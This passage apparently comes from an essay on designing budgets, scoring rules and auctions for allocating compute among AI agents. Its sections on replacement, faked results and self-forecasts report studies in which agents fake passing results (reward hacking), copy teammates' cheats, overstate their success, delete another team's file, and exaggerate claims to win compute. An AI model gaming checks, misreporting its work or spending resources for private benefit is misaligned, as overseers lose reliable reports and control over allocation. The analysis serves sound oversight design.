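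Dai also said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. A pause like this would undermine any budget that carries over. If an agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its saved credits will be useless next quarter, 100 saved credits are worth 75 to it, and it will spend them now unless the balance grows by a third.

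Bloomberg's account relies heavily on people who left Google, several of them to start companies. Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for directing compute to its most important priorities. None of this shows whether researchers described their projects more honestly under credits than under central allocation.

### Balances among trading agents

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where 25 agents, five from each of five language models, paid each other to carry out tasks such as data analysis and document editing. All started with the same balance. An agent that hired another had to pay at least half of the agreed price and could decide whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

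After 24 rounds the agents' balances had diverged, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.33 (0 means all agents have the same amount, and 1 means one agent has everything). Without trade, when agents did all their own tasks, the average was 0.42. Trade also increased the surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the compute it used) by 58%.

Agents that had paid others more fully tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good payment record helps an agent prosper. The correlation fits that explanation but leaves about four-fifths of the variation in wealth unexplained, and richer agents may have found it easier to pay in full. Agents also underpaid for 14% of the work that met an objective standard, because they found it hard to judge quality.

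These agents traded using money they earned from tasks, and they didn't report the value of research proposals to a principal. Even so, the results suggest that a principal should expect equal starting budgets to become unequal. That is harmless if the agents with high balances also have the best new projects. Otherwise, compute goes to agents that did well in the past, while an agent with an excellent idea but a low balance has to wait for its balance to refill.

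Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in a special agent currency to allocate resources fairly. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One gives way, receives currency from the other, and spends it later on a request that matters more to its user. A carry-over budget allows this kind of trade across time. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may negotiate better deals, which would let them build up balances even if their needs are no more urgent.

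### Stable frequencies

A quota of three labels in ten is right only if about three proposals in ten are good. Suppose a better model raises the number of good proposals to six in ten. The agent must now leave three good proposals unlabelled, and the principal won't notice from the reports, since it still receives three labels. If the number falls to one, two labels go to poor proposals.

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how much such errors matter. It also gives a guarantee on the number of wrong decisions that no other mechanism without payments can improve on, even when there are few proposals.

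If the principal doesn't know the frequencies, linking decisions may gain it nothing. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) considers a principal that chooses the rule that does best under the least favourable distribution of cases. When the agent's and principal's preferences have a similar structure in every decision, this principal can do no better than to treat each decision separately. This worst-case approach is very cautious. A principal with records of several hundred audited proposals knows a good deal about the frequencies, though those records become less useful when it upgrades the model.

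The standard quota also assumes that each proposal's value is independent of the last one's, yet a promising line of research usually stays promising for a while. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies an agent whose value switches between two levels and tends to persist. The best rule entitles the agent to claim a certain number of units in a row. Even under this rule, efficiency falls over time, and the agent can end up with nearly everything or nearly nothing.

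Malenko's account also assumes that project qualities are independent, but it is easier to adjust than a quota. The principal can add to the balance if it can see that good opportunities have become more common.

### An agent about to be replaced

Human researchers value future compute enough that Google offered Goldie more of it to persuade her to stay. A language model might not save any compute if its training rewarded only the current task. Training it over long sequences of projects, where compute used on one is unavailable for the next, could teach it to save.

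Even an agent that has learned to save will do so only if it expects to still be in use when the savings become useful. If an agent with a quota of three labels for ten proposals learns that the principal will retire it after five, it will use all three in the first five. On average only 1.5 of those five proposals are good, so about half the labels go to poor ones.

With a spending account, the principal can offset some risk of replacement by refilling the account faster. The table shows how fast the balance must grow to make saving as attractive as spending, assuming the agent discounts the future only because it might be replaced.

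| Chance of replacement each week | Weekly growth needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

If the chance of replacement is 50% each week, the balance of an agent that saved everything would double weekly, and the few agents that survived for five weeks would have 32 times their original budgets. If replacement is certain, no refill is large enough to make saving worthwhile. An agent with 1,000 GPU-hours left will spend them on anything that gives it a private benefit, because the threat of an empty account no longer deters it.

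*Diagon* offers some indirect evidence. When Liu and colleagues replaced agents six times as fast, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. This is consistent with agents no longer investing in their future, but the experiment didn't measure whether they had stopped. Frequent replacement also destroys relationships and experience, which could explain the decline even if the agents' motives stayed the same.

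A principal can keep an upcoming replacement secret, but an agent may guess it from the release of a new model. Letting the successor inherit the agent's balance helps if the agent cares about the successor's work, as it might if both serve the same team. The account can then belong to the team, but the team must not be able to open more accounts by running copies of the agent.

If none of these measures works, the principal should lower the audit threshold as the agent's replacement date approaches, and eventually check every request before funding it. Such checks work even on an agent that will make no more proposals.

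## Rewarding agents on realised results

Once a funded project has finished, the principal can compare the result with the agent's claim and reward the agent accordingly. Soviet planners introduced a bonus scheme of this kind in 1971. Under their older system, factories earned bonuses for beating their targets, so managers understated what they could produce to get low targets. The new scheme penalised errors in both directions, so a similar one could also discourage agents from overstating the value of their proposals to get compute.

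### A bonus for an accurate promise

Weitzman (1976) analysed the scheme in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. The manager chooses a target and earns a bonus at one rate for every unit of the target. Each unit produced beyond the target adds to the bonus at a lower rate, and each unit of shortfall reduces it at a higher rate. Suppose the three rates are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and an agent knows its project will be worth exactly 60 points.

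| Promise | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 + 0.5 × 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 − 1.5 × 20 | 50 |

When the agent is unsure of the result, raising its promise by one point gains it 0.5 if the project reaches the higher figure and loses it 0.5 if the project falls short. It should therefore raise its promise until the two are equally likely, which happens at the median of its forecast. For other rates, the best promise is the one for which

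chance of meeting the promise = (shortfall rate − promise rate) / (shortfall rate − overshoot rate)

With a shortfall rate of 2, the agent promises an amount it has a two-thirds chance of reaching. Weitzman recommends setting the rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected extra unit, and the loss from an unexpected shortfall. A principal that has already reserved GPUs for follow-up work loses a lot from a shortfall, so it should set a high shortfall rate and expect cautious promises, especially from an agent that dislikes risk.

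The median is less useful for research projects that either work or fail. Suppose A, B and C each have a project worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, with success chances of 80%, 60% and 40%. The projects are still worth 80, 60 and 40 points on average. With the original rates, A and B both promise 100 and C promises 0, so the principal can't tell whether A's or B's project is better. Raising the shortfall rate to 2 lets the principal tell them apart, because B then promises 0 as well.

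The scheme also works only if a good result doesn't make the agent's future terms worse. Planners tended to base the next target on the last result, which gave factories a reason to hold back. Weitzman calls this the ratchet principle. The reform weakened it by fixing the terms for five years at a time. A principal could likewise promise to keep its agents' rates the same for a set number of projects.

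### Scoring a stated probability

If the principal wants to know a project's chance of success, it can ask for a probability and use a proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. A common one is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. Here the principal charges the agent

100 × (outcome − stated probability)²

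where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. B believes its chance is 60%.

| B's claim | Charge if B succeeds | Charge if B fails | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 16 | 28 |
| 60% | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| 80% | 4 | 64 | 28 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 40 |

If B's true chance is q and it reports r, the average charge is 100 × [q(1 − q) + (r − q)²]. B can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when B reports q.

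Squaring the error matters because a penalty of 100 times the absolute difference between the outcome and the claim would give B a reason to exaggerate. B's average penalty would be 48 for claiming 60% and only 40 for claiming 100%.

### When funding is worth more than accuracy

The calculation above assumes that B's project runs whatever B reports. Suppose instead that the principal funds only proposals that claim at least an 80% chance of success, and that a funded agent gains a private benefit of 20. If B is honest, it gets no compute and pays no charge. If B claims 80%, it gains 20 but pays 28 on average, a net loss of 8, so it does better to be honest. If the principal halves the charges, B pays only 14 on average and makes a net gain of 6 by exaggerating.

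The number that multiplies the squared error, 100 in the first example, sets the scale of the charges. With a private benefit of 20, an agent breaks even on a claim of 80% when

20 = scale × (0.64 − 0.6 × true chance)

| Scale | Charge after a success | Charge after a failure | True chance above which claiming 80% pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 16 | Any |
| 50 | 2 | 32 | 40% |
| 100 | 4 | 64 | 73% |
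| 125 | 5 | 80 | 80% |

B breaks even at a scale of about 71, but deterring every agent whose chance of success is below 80% requires a scale of 125. An agent that fails then loses 80 points, four times its private benefit. If an agent has only 20 points to lose, no scoring rule will deter it, because even if it were certain to fail, it would lose no more than it gained from the compute. A scale of 125 is still too low for an agent with a private benefit of 40, because that agent gains by claiming 80% whenever its true chance is above 53%.

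Rewarding accuracy instead of penalising errors can make exaggeration more attractive. Under Weitzman's scheme, an agent that promises 80 points to get a 60-point project funded still earns a bonus of 50, while an honest agent without funding earns nothing. Weitzman's factories didn't have this incentive because they would operate regardless of what they promised.

### Bids for a contract that pays only on success

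The principal can avoid asking for a probability by letting agents name a price for success. Suppose it wants one result worth 100 points, and agents use their own credits to buy the compute, with one credit again worth one point. An agent that spends c credits and succeeds with probability q breaks even at a price x when q × x = c, so

break-even price = cost / chance of success

When agents are paid only if they succeed, agent A, which needs 40 credits of compute and has an 80% chance of success, breaks even at a price of 40 / 0.8 = 50 credits. Agent B, which needs 24 credits and has a 60% chance, breaks even at 24 / 0.6 = 40. If the lowest bidder wins and its payment for success is the next-lowest bid, each agent does best by bidding its break-even price, as in a second-price auction. Fradkin and Krishnan ask language models for bids of this kind in *MarketBench*.

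But the lowest bidder may not be the best agent. A's attempt is worth 80 − 40 = 40 points after its cost, and B's is worth 60 − 24 = 36, yet B wins. B's low bid doesn't reflect the 40% chance that the principal gets no result.

A penalty for failure, F, corrects this by making unreliable agents ask for more:

break-even price = (cost + chance of failure × F) / chance of success

With a penalty of 30, A's price rises to 46 / 0.8 = 57.5 and B's to 36 / 0.6 = 60, so A wins. In this example, A wins with any penalty above 24. A much larger penalty could favour a reliable but very expensive agent, so the principal needs a way to choose its size.

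A private benefit lowers an agent's break-even point, just as a lower cost would. If running the project were worth 20 points to each agent and there were no penalty, A would break even at 25 and B at about 7.

### Fault-tolerant mechanism design

In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) study how to assign tasks when only the agents know their costs and chances of failure. They first show that the principal can't just pick the agent that claims the highest chance of success and pay it a fixed amount for succeeding, because every agent with no costs would claim to be certain of success. Choosing on price alone also fails. In an example from *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), a film company keeps hiring a cheap rendering firm that often fails to finish because of staff shortages and technical problems it knew about before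 it bid.

Porter and colleagues extend the logic of Groves payments by making the payment depend on whether the agent completes the task. For a single task, a payment that does this is

value of what the agent delivers − expected surplus from the runner-up

where surplus is a project's expected value minus its cost. In the example, B is the runner-up with a surplus of 36. If A succeeds, it receives 100 − 36 = 64. If A fails, it pays 36. On average it receives 0.8 × 64 − 0.2 × 36 = 44, which leaves 4 after its compute costs.

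Suppose B wins the contract instead of A by claiming a 90% chance of success. B's payment depends on the actual result and on A's surplus of 40, so B receives 60 if it succeeds and pays 40 if it fails. With its real chance of 60%, B receives 20 on average but spends 24 on compute, for an average loss of 4.

The principal ends up with 36 points whether A succeeds or fails, so A bears all the risk. If A fails, it loses the 40 credits it spent on compute and another 36 in penalties. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms can leave agents with large losses. Private benefits also remain a problem, since B would win if its benefit exceeded A's by more than 4 points.

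With several tasks whose values add up, the mechanism is still truthful and efficient, and neither the principal nor an honest agent expects to lose. But two results may be worth more together than apart, such as a new training method and the dataset it needs. Porter and colleagues prove that in this case no mechanism can guarantee all four properties when there are at least two agents and two tasks. Under their mechanism, the principal may lose on average, but the other three properties hold. If one task can't start until another succeeds, an agent's cost also depends on how reliable the other agents are, and honesty is best only if they are honest too.

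These difficulties largely disappear if the principal can verify costs afterwards. It can then reimburse each agent's cost, add a small bonus, and keep nearly all the surplus. This should suit compute, because a cluster records the GPU-hours that each agent uses. But a small bonus gives an agent little reason to care about the result if the agent also has a private benefit.

### An auction based on measured quality

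*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar payment to companies that sell answers from language models. These companies usually charge for the compute a model uses to answer, so they can earn more by using extra compute even when it hardly improves the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The first of two providers can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. The second can reach 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10. If both add a 25% margin, the user prefers the first provider at either accuracy level. That provider chooses 90% because it earns $0.25 instead of about $0.06, even though the extra accuracy costs $0.75 to produce and is worth only $0.40 to the user.

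In the paper's auction, each provider bids a quality and a price. The one offering the greatest value after price wins, and the user pays

quality delivered by the winner − net value offered by the runner-up

The second provider's best offer is 50% accuracy at cost, which has a net value of $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.50. If the first provider uses its cheap mode, it receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and earns $0.65 after costs. With its expensive mode, it would receive $1.30 but earn $0.30, so it chooses the cheap one. Its best price bid is its true cost, whatever the other provider does.

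The total gain to user and provider rises from $0.80 to $1.15. In this example the provider gets all of the increase, and the user's gain falls from $0.55 to $0.50. In simulated markets with models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the best possible total gain was up to 19% higher than the total gain under payment for compute.

The auction relies on a platform that can verify quality. This is easier for a service that answers thousands of similar questions than for a research proposal that runs once. If an agent claims its proposal has an 80% chance of success and the proposal fails, that single failure is weak evidence about whether the claim was honest.

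### Proposals that never get funded

The principal sees results only from the projects it funds, so it can't check the forecasts for those it rejects. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can make a proper scoring rule fail to reward honest forecasts.

Suppose an agent advises the principal on two projects and earns 100 points minus the quadratic charge for the one that runs. It believes the first has a 60% chance of success and the second a 10% chance. An honest forecast earns 76 points on average if the first project runs and 91 if the second does, because the second project's outcome is easier to predict. The agent therefore reports a 5% chance for the first project and 10% for the second. The principal funds the second project and never learns that the report on the first was false.

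Chen, Kash and co-authors later showed that the principal can restore truthful reporting by giving every project some chance of being selected. Suppose the project with the higher forecast runs 90% of the time and the other 10%. When a project runs, the principal divides the agent's reward by that project's chance of being selected. A project with a 10% chance then counts ten times as much when it runs, so both forecasts carry equal weight on average. An honest agent earns an average of 76 + 91 = 167 points, and reporting 5% for the first project lowers its average reward by about 30 points whichever project the principal prefers.

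The principal loses 5 points on average by funding the worse project 10% of the time. Cutting the chance to 1% would reduce this loss to half a point, but the principal would have to multiply some rewards by 100. It might owe an agent nearly 10,000 points for a single accurate forecast, and few principals could credibly promise that.

When each agent submits its own proposal, some claims can also go untested. In the fault-tolerant mechanism, B's claim sets A's terms even though B's project never runs. B gains nothing by exaggerating slightly and still losing, but it also has no reason to be careful. If A, B and C compete for many blocks, the principal can get some evidence about all three by giving one block in ten to a random agent. It loses 2 points per block on average by doing this.

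*No Bidding, No Regret* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2023) describes a repeated auction for goods, such as AI-generated images, that buyers can value only after receiving them. In most rounds, the good goes to the buyer with the highest estimated value, who pays the second-highest estimate. In the rest, a randomly chosen buyer gets it free. After each round, the recipient reports whether the good was worth more than a certain amount, and the mechanism updates its estimates. The average gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The buyers judge the results themselves, but a principal that funds research needs its own measure of what it got.

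### Late and noisy results

If an agent has a 10% chance of being replaced each week and its proposal takes ten weeks to produce a result, the agent has only a 35% chance of still being in use when the result arrives. A penalty of 80 points for failure then deters it about as much as an immediate penalty of 28, unless the principal penalises the agent's team instead.

Random measurement errors do less damage. Suppose an automatic test gives the wrong verdict on 10% of successful projects and 10% of failed ones. The chances that A, B and C pass are then 74%, 58% and 42%, instead of 80%, 60% and 40%. Under a proper scoring rule, the agents report the altered figures, which are closer together but still in the right order. If no outcome ever becomes clear, the principal can only compare the agents' reports with one another or with another model's judgement.

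### Hidden effort

A principal that sees only the result may not know how the agent used its compute. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to run on a task and how many tokens to use, where tokens are the units of text a model processes. The principal pays the agent a share of the output's value. More tokens improve the output, but each adds less than the one before.

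In this model, an agent uses no tokens at all unless its share exceeds a minimum, t, which depends on the cost of tokens and how quickly they improve the output. Above that minimum,

value of the output = highest possible value × (1 − t / share)

and if only one language model is available, the principal's best share is the square root of t. When t is 4%, the principal should offer 20%. The agent then produces 80% of the highest possible value, and the principal keeps four-fifths of that, or 64%. Offering everything would raise the output to 96% but leave the principal with nothing.

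The share also affects which language model the agent uses. Suppose a cheap model can produce up to 50 points and has a minimum share of 2%, while a better model can produce up to 90 and has a minimum of 4%. With a 10% share, the agent uses the cheap model and produces 40 points, of which the principal keeps 36. The agent switches to the better model at a share of about 12%. With a 20% share, it produces 72 points, of which the principal keeps about 58.

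Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of open-weight language models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. When the principal and the agent both used simple learning algorithms, their choices settled close to the predicted ones. The simulation assumed that the principal could measure quality and that the agent had no other use for the compute. An agent that could divert compute to its own work would need a larger share.

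### Faked results

A larger share of the results also gives an agent more to gain by faking them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the work it is supposed to measure. A truthful mechanism doesn't prevent it. If C has a 40% chance of success but can always fake a pass when it fails, its chance of passing is 100%, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting 100%.

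Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same tests. The last column of the table shows what B's 60% chance of success would become if agents whose projects would otherwise fail cheated at these rates and nobody noticed.

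| Model | Runs with cheating | B's apparent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 67.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 85.1% |

If A used GPT-6.2 Astra and B used Grok 4.7, A would appear to have an 80.2% chance of success and B a slightly higher one. The principal would then fund B's project, worth 60 points, instead of A's, worth 80.

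The real rates for research proposals could be quite different. The confidence intervals are wide, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scenarios also cover more than faked results. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating also depends on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges. They passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the challenges without cheating. A principal that paid 100 credits per pass would have spent about 159 per genuine solution. Strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. Serious cases seem rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

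These figures may miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in records of its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the model can overlook cases.

Agents that share a workspace can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. A principal should therefore remove faked results from the shared record as well as refuse to reward them.

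The principal can deter faking by auditing some of the reported successes, but stronger incentives require more audits. Under the quadratic rule with a scale of 125, an agent that claimed an 80% chance of success loses 5 points if it succeeds and 80 if it fails, so faking a success saves it 75 points. If the fine for faking is another 75 points on top of the 80 for failing, the principal must audit half of all reported successes. At a scale of 50, faking saves only 30 points, so with the same fine the principal needs to audit only 29% of them, but any agent with more than a 40% chance of success then gains by claiming 80%.

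## Agents that misjudge their own value or learn how to bid

Until now, A, B and C have known exactly what their projects are worth. Suppose each one honestly reports an estimate that is equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct or 20 points too high. If the principal funds the highest report and breaks ties at random, A wins about 75% of the time and the principal collects 74 points on average, compared with 80 if the estimates were perfect and 60 from a lottery.

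The winning estimate tends to be too high, because an agent is more likely to win when it has overestimated. If all three projects were worth 60 points, the winner would claim 73 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse when bidders compete for the same item.

Errors do more harm when they differ from one agent to another. If all three agents overestimate by 20 points, A still has the highest report. If only C overestimates, by 50 points, it reports 90 and wins with a project worth 40.

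### What six models predicted about themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan built MarketBench to measure how well language models can forecast their own performance. They used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python software, where automatic tests check whether a fix works. They showed each model the problem and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt and how many tokens the attempt would take. They compared these forecasts with the results of real attempts, in which the models could run the tests and revise their work.

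| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

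The models succeeded at about the same rate, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, yet a principal that trusted their forecasts would have thought Gemini far more reliable.

By the quadratic score, only the two Claude models' task-specific forecasts were better than predicting the model's average success rate for every task. The other four models' forecasts were worse.

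All six models underestimated their token use. In the paper's appendix, the median forecast is about 19% of the actual figure. The main text gives 2%, but Krishnan and Fradkin's blog post *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* gives an overall ratio of about 20% and attributes the 2% to Gemini alone. An agent that made the typical error in a compute request would ask for 190 GPU-hours when it needed 1,000, without intending to mislead the principal.

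These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better forecasts. Language models can also misjudge work they have already finished. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models acting as judges scored their own text higher than other text that people considered equally good. This bias could also affect a principal that uses a language model to judge proposals written by the same model.

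### Bids based on mistaken forecasts

Fradkin and Krishnan then used the forecasts to calculate bids for contracts that pay only on success, with a $2 penalty for failure. Each simulated auction had a single bidder. A program drew a reserve price at random between $0 and $1, and the model won the contract if its bid was below that price. It would then receive the reserve price if it solved the task. The bid couldn't affect the payment, so a model did best by bidding its true break-even price, as in a second-price auction.

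Because the penalty is so large, small differences in confidence have a large effect. If we ignore token costs, a model that states a 93% chance of success breaks even at 2 × 0.07 / 0.93 = $0.15 and wins about 85% of the time. At 80.6%, it breaks even at $0.48 and wins about half the time. Below 67%, it needs more than $1 to break even and never wins. In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

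Gemini also earned the most, $0.303 per task, while GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 and no other model earned more than $0.08. Confidence can raise profit when most tasks are solvable, because a cautious model turns down work it could have done. But Gemini's profit is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. Its average confidence and success rate imply a profit of roughly $0.05 per task, about half of what it would have earned by stating 80.6% every time. To earn $0.303, it would have had to lose nearly every auction for a task it couldn't solve, and its forecasts were not good enough for that. The win rates are therefore better evidence of how overconfidence distorts an auction than the profits are.

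### Showing a model its own record

In a follow-up, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short card summarising its results on the other tasks. The card listed the model's success rate, the average chance of success it had stated, and how much it usually underestimated its token use. If the model had attempted at least five other tasks from the same software project, the card also listed its record on those.

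The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. The median token forecast rose from 19% to 25% of actual use. Contracts shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task.

The card gave a model its success rate, but not which tasks it succeeded on. A model that states 79% for every task is right on average, but its reports don't help the principal decide which tasks to give it. Even with the card, the models' forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate.

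### When self-knowledge is worth having

Suppose a task is worth 100 points. One agent uses 10 points' worth of compute per run and can solve half of such tasks, while another uses 40 points' worth and can solve 80%. Whether one can solve a task is unrelated to whether the other can.

| Rule | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Always use the cheap agent | 40 |
| Always use the expensive agent | 40 |
| Run both at once | 40 |
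| Run the cheap agent, then the expensive one if it fails | 60 |
| Use the cheapest agent that knows it can solve the task | 69 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove in a model of this kind that the last rule is always at least as good as the first three. But trying the agents in turn gives most of the improvement without asking them anything. Self-knowledge adds only 9 points here, by preventing attempts that are certain to fail. It matters more when failed attempts use a lot of compute or when the principal can't easily tell whether an attempt failed.

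### A live market and a central router

The same six models also bid for real work on 50 of the tasks. Each stated a price and its chance of success, and a program ranked the bids by expected gain after allowing for cost and the risk of failure. If the winner failed, a different model could make a second attempt.

This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved 24 when it made both attempts itself with the same tools. The difference could easily be due to chance. The market also had six models to choose from, so the comparison couldn't show whether bidding helped.

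To test the bidding, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced it with a central router, a single model that read the tasks and assigned each one to a model. With the router, the models solved 27 tasks. When Fradkin and Krishnan ran the market again under the same conditions, the models solved 23, mainly because Gemini won more of the work and performed poorly. In a version where the models saw their own records, they solved 28.

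The two identical market runs differed by six tasks, more than the gap between the second run and the router. Fradkin and Krishnan warn that this variation makes any single test on 50 tasks imprecise. The results don't establish that the router is better, but they are no evidence that the bids contained information the router lacked.

The tools and compute available made a larger difference. With another set of tools and twice the time limit, GPT-5.2 solved 35 of the 50 tasks, but it used 321 million tokens instead of 4.4 million. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually report their chance of success at each budget. Suppose an agent working on a 100-point project has a 50% chance of success with 100 GPU-hours and a 70% chance with 1,000. The extra 900 GPU-hours add 20 expected points. If they would produce 45 points elsewhere, the principal should grant the agent only 100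 GPU-hours.

### Correcting what agents report

If an agent has repeatedly claimed a 90% chance of success but succeeded only 60% of the time, the principal can treat its next claim of 90% as 60%. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) applies this idea to questions that several models can help to answer. It divides a question into steps and collects a confidence score from each model for each step. A calibrator, trained on public test questions, converts each score into an expected success rate on similar tasks. The step goes to the model with the highest corrected confidence minus a deduction for cost. The models pay nothing, so this "auction" is really a ranking.

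The correction reduced the average gap between one Grok model's confidence and its success rate from 22 percentage points to 2. The next table compares a single model's accuracy with the auction's, before and after correction.

| Test | Single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
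| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With uncalibrated confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five tests. Calibration reversed this, but it barely helped on SciCode because the calibrator was trained on competitive programming problems instead of scientific ones. Calibration explains only part of the improvement on the other tests. On MMLU-Pro, dividing questions into steps accounted for half of the 3.8-point gain, and the final score appears to rely on feedback from the correct answers, without which Agora scored 70.7%. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

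Correcting agents' reports works better when they are mistaken than when they are lying. The models in this experiment had no private benefit from being selected. An agent that does benefit can claim 99% once it learns that the principal treats 90% as 60%. The calibrator's data would then describe a way of reporting that the agent no longer uses.

An agent with a lasting record has some reason not to exaggerate, since each failed claim makes the principal trust the next one less. Like a budget that carries over, a lasting record deters only agents that expect to make more proposals.

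### Predicting performance without asking

The principal can also ignore agents' reports of their own ability and predict their performance from past results. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network in which clients send requests to language models run by different owners. The system continually updates its predictions of each model's delay, cost and answer quality, using observable facts such as the length of the request, the model's current workload and how much of the conversation the model already has in memory. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total value after costs and charges clients VCG payments.

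The average prediction errors were between 7% and 10%. On one set of conversations, IEMAS cost 27% less than the cheapest competing router. The paper's headline figure of 35% comes from a comparison with a more expensive router. On another set, IEMAS cost 3% more than the cheapest competitor.

The paper proves that clients do best by reporting their values truthfully. It assumes that the models' owners are honest about costs, which the system calculates from token counts. That is reasonable for compute use, but the value of a research proposal is harder to predict. A router handles thousands of similar requests, while a principal may see only a few dozen proposals, each for something new. If past results could predict a proposal's value as well as the agent can, the principal would have no reason to ask for a report.

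Fradkin and Krishnan favour a scoring auction, in which the principal uses each agent's record to adjust its bid for reliability. An agent would then need more than a confident claim to win, but could still report information that its record doesn't show. Their experiments suggest that current models have little such information to report.

### The cost of forming a bid

An agent may be able to use compute to improve its estimate of its proposal's value. Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2001 that this changes how agents should prepare for an auction. Agents may even use compute to estimate their rivals' values.

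Suppose winning a second-price auction is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100 points to B, and a pilot run would reveal which. If the highest rival bid is 80, B loses without the pilot because it bids its average value of 60. With the pilot, B bids 100 half the time and gains 20 points when it does, so the pilot is worth 10 points on average. If the rival bid is 95, the pilot is worth 2.5 points. If the rival bid is 10, the pilot is worth nothing, because B should win in either case.

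A pilot that costs 8 points is therefore worth running only in the first case. Once B knows its value, it can bid truthfully without considering its rivals, but it has to consider them when deciding how much to learn about that value.

Preparing bids also uses compute that the principal could have put into projects. In MarketBench's live market, several models inspected each task before one received it, which is partly why the market used 5.8 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for GPT-5.2 working alone. Agora has to query every eligible model separately about its confidence for every step.

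### Whether language models bid truthfully

Even an agent that knows its value may not bid it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, told language models what an item was worth to them, between $0 and $49, and asked them to bid in second-price auctions with three bidders. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. The models also wrote short plans, most commonly to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but not in a second-price auction.

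The models did better in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at each step whether to stay in. Average shortfalls dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. A bidder only has to check whether the price is still below its value, without considering what the others might bid.

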